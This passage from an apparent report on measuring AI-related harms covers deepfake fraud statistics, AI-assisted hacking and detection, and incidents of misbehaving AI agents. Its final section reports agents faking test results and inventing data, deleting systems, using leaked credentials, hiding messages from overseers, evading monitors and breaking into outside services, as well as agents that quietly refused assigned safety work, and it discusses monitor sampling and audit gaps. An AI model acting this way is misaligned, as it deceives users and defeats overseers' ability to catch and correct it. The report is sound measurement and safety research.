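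Identity documents probably stand out because a bank inspects them itself. If a fraudster opens an account with a generated passport photo, the bank has the image and can examine it again after something goes wrong. But when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to persuade her father to send money, the bank sees only the transfer. Suspicious-activity reports therefore probably over-represent deepfakes used against banks compared with those used against their customers.

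The reports also depend on someone suspecting a deepfake and writing it down. FinCEN gives banks key terms to describe such cases, and a FinCEN (2026) release on relationship scams still refers banks to the deepfake alert for instructions. The instructions should make the reports easier to find, but they may also prompt staff to mention deepfakes more often, so a rise in reports after November 2024 could be partly due to the alert.

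Banks and cryptocurrency firms can report a great deal of fraud without mentioning AI. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports, filed between September 2023 and December 2025, about suspected cryptocurrency investment scams worth $12.7 billion. Its announcement describes false identities and imitation investment sites but gives no figure for AI. According to The Record, banks reported about $6.4 billion of the total and often noticed the scam when a customer sent money to a cryptocurrency company. By then the scammer had already persuaded the customer, with or without AI. These reports are a small part of the system, which received more than 4.1 million suspicious-activity reports in 2025 alone, according to Thomson Reuters.

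### Is deepfake fraud becoming more dangerous?

Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods to see whether exposure to a harm is growing and whether the harm per exposure is growing. They call a harm unclassifiable when the evidence can't support an answer, as they did with deepfake investment scams in the United States for 2024 and 2025.

Both parts of the calculation were difficult. IC3 had no AI label in 2024, so the calculation used all investment fraud, where complaints rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. A search of the AI Incident Database found 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The estimated number of people harmed was between 13 and 1,101 in 2024 and between 23 and 970,166 in 2025. These ranges are so wide that they give almost no information about the trend.

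One illustrative estimate of how many victims there might be starts with the roughly 62,000 complaints in 2025 about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media, and multiplies them by 20 to account for unreported cases, giving 1.24 million victims. This assumes that every one of those frauds involved a deepfake, but victims mentioned AI in only 4,356 investment complaints, about one-fourteenth as many.

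Exposure was even harder to estimate. The right denominator is the number of times fraudsters approached someone with a deepfake, but there is no public count, and people who ignore a fake video rarely report it. Security companies have published figures showing steep increases in the deepfakes they detect, but these cover other kinds of attack and other places. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that exposure grew faster than harm, so that each attempt became less likely to succeed, but they treat this as a guess.

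They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by using the population that might be targeted as the denominator, instead of the people fraudsters actually targeted, and they call this a rather weak denominator. Suppose the number of victims doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in a country of 250 million people. Measured against the population, the risk has doubled. But if fraudsters made 100,000 calls in the first year and 400,000 in the second, the share of calls that succeeded fell from 1% to 0.5%. The public got better at resisting the calls, or the calls got worse, and the increase in harm came entirely from volume. Blocking calls would then be a better response than more warnings, but a government that used the population as the denominator would have no way to tell.

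### Decisions that depend on knowing about AI

A bank might reasonably argue that it can hold an unusual payment, question the customer and close the fraudster's account without knowing whether a person or AI wrote the messages. British payment scams fell by about a fifth after a rule required banks to refund victims whether or not AI was involved. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* argues that banks can see a victim raising the money, for example by emptying a retirement account, before they can prove that the payment is fraudulent.

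The objection is mostly right about payments. Cryptocurrency, which featured in 72% of investment fraud according to ASIS International, makes payment controls harder to apply because a bank can't stop a transfer between two digital wallets. But that is true with or without AI, and banks can still question customers when they first move money to an exchange. If payment controls were the only defence, a missing AI label would matter little.

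Other defences do depend on whether a fraud used AI. If a bank confirms a customer's identity by voice, or by comparing a selfie with a passport, a good fake defeats the check. The bank needs to know how often this happens before it can decide whether to replace the check, and it can't learn that from losses recorded only as "account fraud". Advice to the public can also go out of date. Telling people to look for spelling mistakes, or to trust a familiar voice, may do harm once fraudsters routinely write without errors and clone voices.

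Of all those defending against fraud, AI developers most need to know which losses involved AI, because nothing else connects them to the losses. Gressel and colleagues found that one line of instructions was enough to make commercial models deny being an AI. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing this will find $893 million in losses labeled as AI-related in the official figures, though the true total could be several times higher. Even a larger figure may not change what the developer spends, because it doesn't refund the victims.

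Attribution also matters for predicting future fraud. Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87% of the staff in one compound handled opening contact and trust-building, which is mostly scripted text. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to automating this work, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. If that changes, police raids on compounds will stop less fraud, since an operation with few workers is easier to move. Payment records would show the effect only after losses had grown.

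Some AI-assisted frauds involve no suspicious payment. When a company hires someone who used a false voice in the interview, it pays an ordinary salary into an ordinary account, so payment controls won't stop the fraud. A check during hiring may be the company's best chance to prevent the harm. Whether that check is worth paying for depends on how many applicants are impostors and what they do once they have a login, and the FBI's $13 million figure doesn't measure either.

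## AI-assisted hacking: extortion announces itself, stolen information does not

North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities can keep their access for months. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for its clients, measures *dwell time*, which is how long an intruder has access before being detected. In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time for these workers was 122 days. Mandiant's 2025 median for espionage was also 122 days, but the median for all its investigations was 14 days.

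Whether a victim notices an AI-assisted hack depends largely on whether the attacker needs them to. Criminals who lock a company's files must contact the company to get paid. Spies lose their access if the victim finds out, and their theft is hard to notice because the owner still has the original information.

### Who notices first

In Mandiant's ransomware cases, where criminals typically lock a victim's systems and demand payment, victims first learned of the intrusion from the attacker 44% of the time. They discovered 41% of these intrusions themselves, and outsiders such as the police or security researchers alerted them to the other 15%. Across all cases, victims discovered 52% of intrusions themselves, outsiders alerted them to 34% and attackers to 14%. Because the outsiders' share was lower for ransomware, it must have been above 34% for the other intrusions. Outsiders also tended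 to spot intrusions later, after a median of 25 days, compared with nine days when organisations detected the intruder themselves.

| Type of intrusion | Does the attacker need the victim to know? | Who tends to notice first | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Yes, to get paid | The victim, often from the attacker's demand | Until the demand arrives, at the latest |
| Data theft for extortion | Yes, after the theft | The victim, from the attacker's demand | The theft can take hours, and the demand follows |
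| Espionage | No | The victim, an outside researcher or an AI developer | Median of 122 days in the cases someone found |
| Access held for later use | Only if someone uses it for extortion | Often nobody until someone uses it | From under a minute to more than a year |
| Copying an AI model's weights | No | The model's developer, if anyone | No public figures |

Access that criminals hold for later use can lead to a visible crime. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the criminals got in through an earlier compromise, often by another group. The first break-in tends to look like a minor infection, so victims miss it. The median time before a second group takes over the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

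Spies can hold access for much longer. Intrusions involving one stealthy program lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days. By the time they find the intruder, they may be unable to tell how the break-in happened or what the intruder took. Outsiders sometimes find such campaigns before the victims do. According to SecurityWeek, Google researchers reported in June 2026 that a China-linked group had spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America for several years.

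The 122 days are probably an underestimate, because Mandiant can only time intrusions that someone has found. If half of all espionage operations are never discovered, the median operation goes undetected indefinitely. Better detection could raise the figure, because finding old intrusions adds long dwell times to the data. Mandiant's overall median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, which the company attributes largely to espionage and North Korean workers.

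A thief who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, also leaves the original in place and can run the copy in private. The developer might notice an unusual file transfer, but no outage or ransom note would alert it. Imitating a model is easier to spot because the attacker has to send the developer's model a great many questions. Mandiant describes attackers who do this through "distillation", which means training another model on the original's answers.

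### Extortion that stays private

A ransom demand reveals the attack to the victim, but not to the public. Few organisations publicly admit to paying, as ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* notes. Criminals usually demand cryptocurrency, and anyone can see the payments on its public ledger, but only with account addresses, not names. Paying doesn't necessarily end the harm. When Britain's National Crime Agency acted against the LockBit ransomware group, it found stolen data that the group had kept after victims paid.

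The mix of known attacks depends on who is counting. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, examined incidents that British operators had to report because they disrupted essential services. All five cyberattacks that health services in England reported for 2024 were ransomware. But 5 of the 14 real attacks described in US government advisories that year were espionage, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later put ransomware at 10% of its most serious incidents. Reporting rules based on disruption will mostly capture ransomware, because spies try to avoid disrupting the systems they break into.

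### Where the 3% estimate comes from

Ali and Hicks also cite a 2022 analysis of American companies that compared public reports with insurance claims and estimated that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. A company that keeps an attack out of the news will often still claim for the cost, so claims can reveal incidents missing from the public record.

The researchers used data on more than 30,000 cyber insurance policies, including any claims, and more than 100,000 publicly reported incidents from news sites, company filings and other sources. For companies of each size, they estimated how often insured companies made claims and how often companies appeared in the public record, then divided the first rate by the second. The result was over 100 for companies with the lowest revenues and about 1 for those with the highest. They multiplied the number of public incidents at each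 size by this ratio to estimate the total, and concluded that 3% of all incidents were public.

Most American companies have revenues below $1 million, so the 3% mainly describes small companies. Applying it to large ones would repeat the mistake of using a single multiplier for every type of fraud. Suppose small companies suffer 1,000 incidents, of which 10 become public, and large companies suffer 50, all of which become public. The public record then includes 60 of 1,050 incidents, or about 6%. Large companies account for 83% of the public incidents but less than 5% of all incidents. An analyst who multiplied each group's public incidents by 17.5 would get the total right but would estimate 875 incidents at large companies instead of 50.

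Ransomware needed a higher multiplier than hacking or tricking employees into giving up data. The researchers think this is probably because companies had to disclose stolen personal data but not ransomware. Ransomware was therefore the least likely of these attacks to become public, even though it is the hardest for victims to overlook. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a plausible range for ransomware of 1.1 to 5.5 times the average for companies of the same size.

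Wholesalers had the highest multiplier of the five industries in the analysis and retailers the lowest, perhaps because retailers hold more personal data and so have more to disclose. For retailers with revenues above about $10 million, the method implied fewer incidents than the public record already contained, which is impossible. The researchers had too little data to study every combination of size and industry, so they assumed that the two effects multiply. They concluded that this assumption may not hold for retail.

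The 3% figure could be too low or too high. The database of companies listed too many tiny firms, which exaggerates under-reporting among the companies that dominate the result. However, the published formula divides claims by years of insurance but public incidents only by the number of companies, even though those incidents span decades. Unless the researchers adjusted for this elsewhere, the true share is below 3%. Insured companies may also differ from uninsured ones.

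Most importantly for espionage, companies don't file insurance claims for intrusions they haven't noticed. The 3% is a share of the incidents that companies knew about and thought worth a claim, so the share of all intrusions that become public must be lower.

Trends in the public record are also unreliable. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) warns that recent years appear to have had fewer incidents than they did, because many have not yet been reported.

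### What British businesses say

Surveys of businesses can count incidents that never became public. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). This survey is the source of the estimate that 19% of businesses, about 267,000, had been victims of cybercrime within a year. That figure doesn't conflict with the American 3%, which is the share of incidents that became public, not the share of businesses that were victims.

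Nearly all of the 19% is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to staff. Only 3% of businesses had experienced any other cybercrime. Phishing makes up an even larger share of the number of crimes, accounting for all but about 70,000 of the 5.19 million.

| What businesses identified in 12 months | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% | 69% |
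| Phishing attacks | 38% | 63% |
| Ransomware | 1% | 7% |
| Outsiders gaining access to files or networks | 1% | 3% |

Espionage and quiet data theft would appear in the last row. Ignoring weighting, 1% of the sample is about 21 businesses, and 3% of the 155 large businesses is about five. Intrusions like these may really be rare among ordinary firms, which have little that a foreign government wants. But while staff can see a phishing email in their inbox, detecting an outsider who is reading files usually takes monitoring, and only 30% of businesses monitor their users. DSIT suggests that small firms may report fewer attacks partly because they are worse at identifying them. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* acknowledges that the survey may systematically underestimate breaches because organisations can only report the ones they detected.

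The median cost that businesses reported for their most disruptive breach was £0, and 95% reported £4,000 or less. Those figures may be accurate for phishing emails that nobody fell for, but a business whose designs were stolen could lose a contract years later and not connect it with the theft. A business that budgets based on the losses it can see has little reason to look for losses like that.

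Among businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40% reported their most disruptive one to someone outside the organisation. That is far above 3%, but telling an outside body doesn't make an incident public, and businesses are most likely to report their worst breach.

### What AI developers can see

Companies that run AI models can see an attacker's requests, which victims cannot, sometimes while the attack is still under way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used its model Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main steps.

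Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of break-ins. The report gives no date for the first one, so the detection time can't be compared with Mandiant's 122 days, and it doesn't say whether any victims already knew they had been breached.

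Even a developer with the full transcripts can't measure the harm just by counting the thefts that Claude described, because some never happened. Claude often overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes invented data, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases of both covert data theft and open extortion from December 2025 to August 2026. A group with links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole data and threatened to publish it. In one case they went from first access to bulk theft within hours.

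The extortion cases also show that one victim can know about a theft while others don't. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Criminals usually send their demand to the provider, so its customers may learn of the theft only if the provider tells them or the data leaks.

Other developers publish similar accounts. Mengesha and colleagues summarise 2024 reports in which OpenAI and Google said that attackers were mostly using their models to work faster, not to do anything new. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations of victims' networks and on records from Gemini, Google's model, which show some of the attackers' requests. The November edition also covers tools that Google doesn't make.

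These reports cover selected cases, so they don't measure how much AI-assisted hacking occurs. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable ones, not typical misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is broader and classifies a year of malicious activity on Claude by the techniques attackers used. Its 832 cases include only banned accounts with enough detail to assess, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. An increase in bans next year could mean more hacking or better detection.

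### What developers cannot see

Anthropic says it can see only the use of Claude, so it can't track an attacker who switches to another company's model. No developer can see what an attacker does with an *open-weight* model, one whose weights the developer has published, when it runs on private computers. If bans push attackers towards such models, developers will record less misuse even if hacking doesn't fall.

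The account holder may also be a victim. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attacker stole an organisation's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. To the service's developer, the requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

An AI developer's records of an attack may be gone before the victim notices it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that Anthropic now requires queries to its Fable model to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect misuse. If a victim discovers a spy after 122 days and asks what the AI did, the developer may no longer have the records, unless it had already flagged the account.

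Investigators on the victim's side, by contrast, can examine the network but not the computer on which the attacker wrote the messages and code. They see AI when the attacker uses it inside the victim's systems, as Mandiant did in one case of stolen login details. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, says Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", because most still came from human and systemic failures. Attackers could still have used AI widely, because an unpatched server is a human failure whether a person or an AI found it, and the investigator sees the same evidence in both cases.

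### Why a study of large financial firms gave no answer

Financial firms should be among the easier victims to study, since they have money to investigate breaches and many must disclose them. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many firms with more than 1,000 employees suffered data breaches from AI-enabled attacks, comparing the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. They counted an attack as AI-enabled if the attacker used AI in any way. They concluded that public evidence was not enough to tell whether the harm was rising or falling, or whether each attack was becoming more dangerous.

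Incident databases had almost no matching cases. The AI Incident Database had one in the first year and two in the second. The best alternative was the annual breach report by the telecoms company Verizon, which combines cases from investigators, insurers and law enforcement.

| Confirmed breaches in finance and insurance | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 927 | 1,300 |
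| Known to be large firms | 117 | 50 |
| Size unknown | 648 | 892 |

Breaches rose by 40% across the sector but fell by 57% among firms known to be large. Most breaches were at firms of unknown size, so the number at large firms in Verizon's data could be from 117 to 765 in the first year and from 50 to 942 in the second. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the apparent fall to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data.

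The number of attacks was even harder to find. At large firms, about 87% of recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second were confirmed breaches, compared with 28% and 34% across all financial firms. Large firms are unlikely to be that much worse at stopping attacks. They probably deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only when data has been taken. Without a count of failed attacks, nobody can calculate how often attacks succeed.

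None of the sources recorded whether AI played a part in a breach, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve it. They based this partly on Verizon's 2026 report, which used Anthropic's data on 793 malicious users and found that the median user had sought help with about 15 techniques. But the data covered only people Anthropic had caught using its AI, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all attackers use AI. And if every attack counts as AI-enabled, the label doesn't separate the harm AI adds from the harm hackers were already doing.

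Mengesha and colleagues suggest that the authorities that receive financial firms' breach reports may have enough data for a better answer. Those reports could establish how many large firms were breached. They could show AI's role only if the firms knew about it, and a bank can't see which tools its attacker used.

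## When AI systems fail: loud breakdowns, quiet errors and unauthorised actions

A company whose own AI system fails usually has a record of what the system did, unlike the victim of a hack. Whether anyone reads that record depends largely on the kind of failure.

*Loud breakdowns*, such as an outage, a deleted database or a car crash, have a known time, place and cost. *Quiet errors*, such as a wrong figure in a report, a security hole in new code or a faked test result, look like finished work, so people accept them, and the damage later looks like a different problem. *Unauthorised actions* are things done without permission by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. They may not have harmed anyone yet, and people often find them only by reading the logs.

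An error can go unnoticed until it causes a visible loss. *Scheming in the wild*, the study of posts on X, describes a case in which a Claude coding agent claimed to have saved a user's files and confirmed it when the user asked. The files existed only in the agent's working memory, and they disappeared when the system condensed that memory.

### Loud breakdowns

Kiro, an AI coding tool used internally at Amazon Web Services, deleted and recreated a software environment, causing a 13-hour outage, according to *Scheming in the wild*. Another coding agent ran a command that wiped an education service's entire infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions. A third was supposed to clear a cache but deleted everything on the user's drive. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency project's funds sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for far less,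 and the token's price fell by 60%.

The owners of these systems could hardly miss the damage, and they bore much of it themselves, so they had reason to act. The cause remains unclear. The researchers think that misread instructions could explain the deletions and the outage at least as well as hidden aims could. The cause doesn't matter to a company deciding whether to keep backups, because its losses are the same either way, but it does matter to the AI's developer. Teaching a model to understand instructions better won't help if it understood them and ignored them.

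Loud breakdowns also make up a large share of what users report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* catalogues 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. The reports are unverified, and an AI model sorted them. Destructive actions feature in 622 reports (17%), while the three categories closest to faked work (exploiting a scoring rule, faking a metric and tampering with tests) feature in at most 349 (under 10%). Users probably miss many fakes, since agents fake results fairly often in controlled tests, but people who have lost files also have more reason to post.

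Most reports describe little harm. The AI rated 41% as involving no real damage and 38% as involving a recoverable loss, while 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm.

### Quiet errors

In May 2026, an OpenAI model in training was asked to find earnings data by county. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, who cite OpenAI's own report, the model tried disposable email addresses, searched GitHub for leaked access keys and logged in with one, but still got no data. It then gave nine figures and claimed to have copied them from a chart on the website.

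Anyone who needed those nine figures would have had no reason to doubt them. If a budget based on them went wrong a year later, the organisation would record a forecasting mistake. Similarly, one user in *Scheming in the wild* received win rates and profits for a trading strategy that the AI had never tested on the user's data. If the user had traded on them, any loss would have been recorded as a bad trade.

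Nobody knows how common such errors are in ordinary work, because checking every answer would take up much of the time that the AI saved. Some testers plant known errors to see how many get caught, which a later section covers. The closest published measurements come from tests of *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets credit for a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the company has tested 20 models this way. Faisal (2026) reports the highest of the rates below in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and adds that the seven lowest all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

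| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in these averages mean little. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and a few more cheats in that scenario would raise its score to 1.1%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to arise this way. But neither figure measures how often the model cheats in an office, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and keeps them private, and real tasks may offer more or fewer chances to cheat.

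Cheating by an AI agent can escape notice. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, according to Faisal. The person who set the task would see that space had been freed, while the other team would find the file missing and might never learn why.

### How the count depends on the counter

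Published cheating rates vary widely even for similar tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking challenges with rules about what they may do. AISI found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to break the rules at least some of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each.

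*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With no warning against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes, or about 15% of the runs without a warning.

Kouremetis points out that earlier audits found much less cheating. One found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and another, by the US standards agency NIST, found it in 0.3% of the logs for one set of hacking tasks. Part of the gap comes from the denominator, since a share of all logs will be lower than a share of successful runs. Newer models may also cheat more. The method matters too, because NIST searched old logs with an automated tool and had people check the successful cheating it flagged. This removes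 false alarms but can't add cases the tool missed, so NIST cautions that its figures show only what the tool detected.

AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds for the same reason. It reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and reports that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated without being caught. That claim depends on the quality of the review, since AISI would not know about any cheating it missed.

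Asking models about their own cheating doesn't help much. When AISI asked them about runs in which they had tried to cheat, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, and some said it was allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. A user who relies on a model's own account of its work has no independent evidence of what it did.

In the Dreadnode study, the strictest instructions not to cheat cut the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. They also shifted the remaining cheating from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure, which a less thorough audit might miss.

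### How people noticed the 2026 incidents

Between May and September 2026, a series of reports described AI agents acting without permission at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Lemieux and Abouzeid compiled a record of these actions from the reports and from outside investigations. It shows that the actions were hard to notice and count, even for organisations that held the logs.

At OpenAI, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in an internal software repository on 12 May, and had reached the internet from there by 26 May. A team at the company noticed problems in late May, but the warning did not lead to an adequate response. On 4 July the unauthorised activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages and with them some of the evidence. By 8 July the agents had set up their message board again.

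The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security software linked the first signs but rated the alert too low to call out staff. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

The first counts were too low. The best example is in Hugging Face's technical timeline of the attack, which Lemieux and Abouzeid cite. The first automated scan for exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys, found only a quarter of those the company recovered after reproducing the attacker's decoding.

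Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later spent six days inside OpenAI investigating what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers reviewed almost nothing from before 7 July, so these counts leave out the activity in May and June. They used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, including for experiments. Few outsiders could pay that much to study one week of activity, and they would still need OpenAI to give them the logs.

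Most agent activity gets less attention than that. In two other cases that OpenAI disclosed, its monitors covered 20% of samples, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, who cite OpenAI's *Encouraging Deception in Compaction Summaries* and *Our Framework for Reporting Model Misalignment*. In the first case, models had been writing themselves notes with instructions to hide mistakes, and the monitor caught this six weeks later.

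If a monitor reads a random 20% of samples and recognises everything it reads, the chance that it misses a behaviour which occurs $n$ times is

$$0.8^n$$

A random 20% sample misses a single occurrence 80% of the time, all of ten occurrences 11% of the time, and all of 50 almost never. Partial coverage therefore works well for common behaviour, where multiplying the count by five gives a fair estimate of the total. It works badly for a rare action that does great damage in one occurrence. The models often followed the instructions to hide mistakes, so low coverage probably wasn't the only reason for the six-week delay.

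Anthropic's count also rose, from three incidents to four. *Investigating Three Incidents in Our Cybersecurity Evaluations*, published in July, described Claude models that had reached real systems during hacking exercises. By September, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* had added a fourth, because a later review found transcripts that the first scan had missed. The first scan therefore caught at most three-quarters of the incidents.

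In another Anthropic case, agents working on a safety experiment quietly stopped doing part of the job. One declined to invent new ways for models to misbehave, and others that read the shared notebook also declined. The experiment's metrics looked normal, and people took three days to notice.

Transluce, an outside research lab, searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, and published *Early Rogue AI Agent Activity and Attempts to Hack Found on Urlquery.Net*. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that its findings moved the earliest known rogue agent activity from May to March, and possibly to November 2025. Transluce didn't need any developer's permission, but it could find only agents that had left traces on that one site, and it couldn't always tell whose they were.

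The companies have not finished their own review. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI has petabytes of agent logs that will take months to examine, and has been notifying dozens of third parties. California and EU laws require developers to report some serious incidents, but few of these cases appear to meet California's definition.

### A count with a denominator

AISI's incident is unusual because the institute published how many runs it checked as well as how many went wrong. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team found that an agent had been using fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour.

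That alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The agent used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, and without those restrictions the alert might not have gone off.

Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

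| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

From these figures, an outsider can tell that the behaviour was neither a one-off nor normal for every model, which they cannot tell for the other incidents. But 44 runs without an incident do not rule out the behaviour in the five other models. If those models shared a true rate of 5%, they would produce that result about one time in ten. The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so some of the 10 runs might have been uneventful without the earlier ones.

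The rate also reflects the test conditions. AISI had allowed internet access and deliberately switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible to complete by permitted means. AISI doesn't know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere and is checking its past evaluations for cases that nobody noticed at the time.

### Counting from public posts

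Researchers without access to logs can look for cases that users have made public. For *Scheming in the wild*, Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat.

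| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap AI model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and that scheming, or something related to it, is a more likely explanation than an ordinary mistake. But posts could score 5 with partial evidence or doubtful credibility, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

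They tested the scoring on 52 posts. The AI agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the two reviewers agreed with each other (0.70). An average of two opinions is less erratic than a single opinion and so easier to match, so the higher score doesn't mean the AI is a better judge than a person.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of scheming can't explain the whole increase. The remaining factor of about 2.9 could come from agents misbehaving more often, people using agents much more, or users getting better at posting evidence. Several popular agent tools came out during those months. The researchers didn't know how many tasks agents carried out, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

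The people who post tend to be technically literate, so coding agents dominate the data and AI in schools or hospitals hardly appears. Some screenshots could be fake. The bias towards dramatic cases hides dull incidents and draws attention to striking ones that may have another explanation.

In the highest-scoring incident, which the scoring model rated 8 out of 9, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. *Scheming in the wild* reports that the agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not ask for such a post. But Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence that the agent acted on its own, because the owner had been anonymous.

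Incident totals vary widely depending on which cases a catalogue includes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

| Catalogue | Entries | What gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Lemieux and Abouzeid | 18 | Incidents with an accessible first-hand source, February to September 2026 |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | 44 | Documented cases of agents clearly acting against the user's intention |
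| *Scheming in the wild* | 698 | Posts on X with an image or chat link that an AI scored at least 5 out of 9 |
| Reward Hacking in the Wild | 3,607 | Posts on other sites that an AI classified as misbehaviour with high confidence |

None of these totals estimates how often agents misbehave. A larger catalogue mostly has a lower bar.

### Why nobody books the loss

In a hypothetical example, a company gives an agent 100 coding tasks. The agent completes 80, openly fails 10, and fakes the other 10 so that they pass their tests. The manager sees 90 finished tasks instead of 80, and the agent's developer sees a satisfied customer. Repairing the faked work may eventually cost more than doing it properly would have, but the expense will be recorded as software maintenance, perhaps in another team's budget. The loss can therefore go unrecorded as an AI failure even if the user and the developer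 are both honest.

Benchmarks have the same weakness. When a developer reports how many tasks its model passed, cheating raises the score. In the Dreadnode study, cheating made some models look up to five times as capable as they were. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic called one hacking benchmark "saturated", with pass rates near 100%, without an audit for cheating.

AI agents may need little prompting to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing what any teammate did. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

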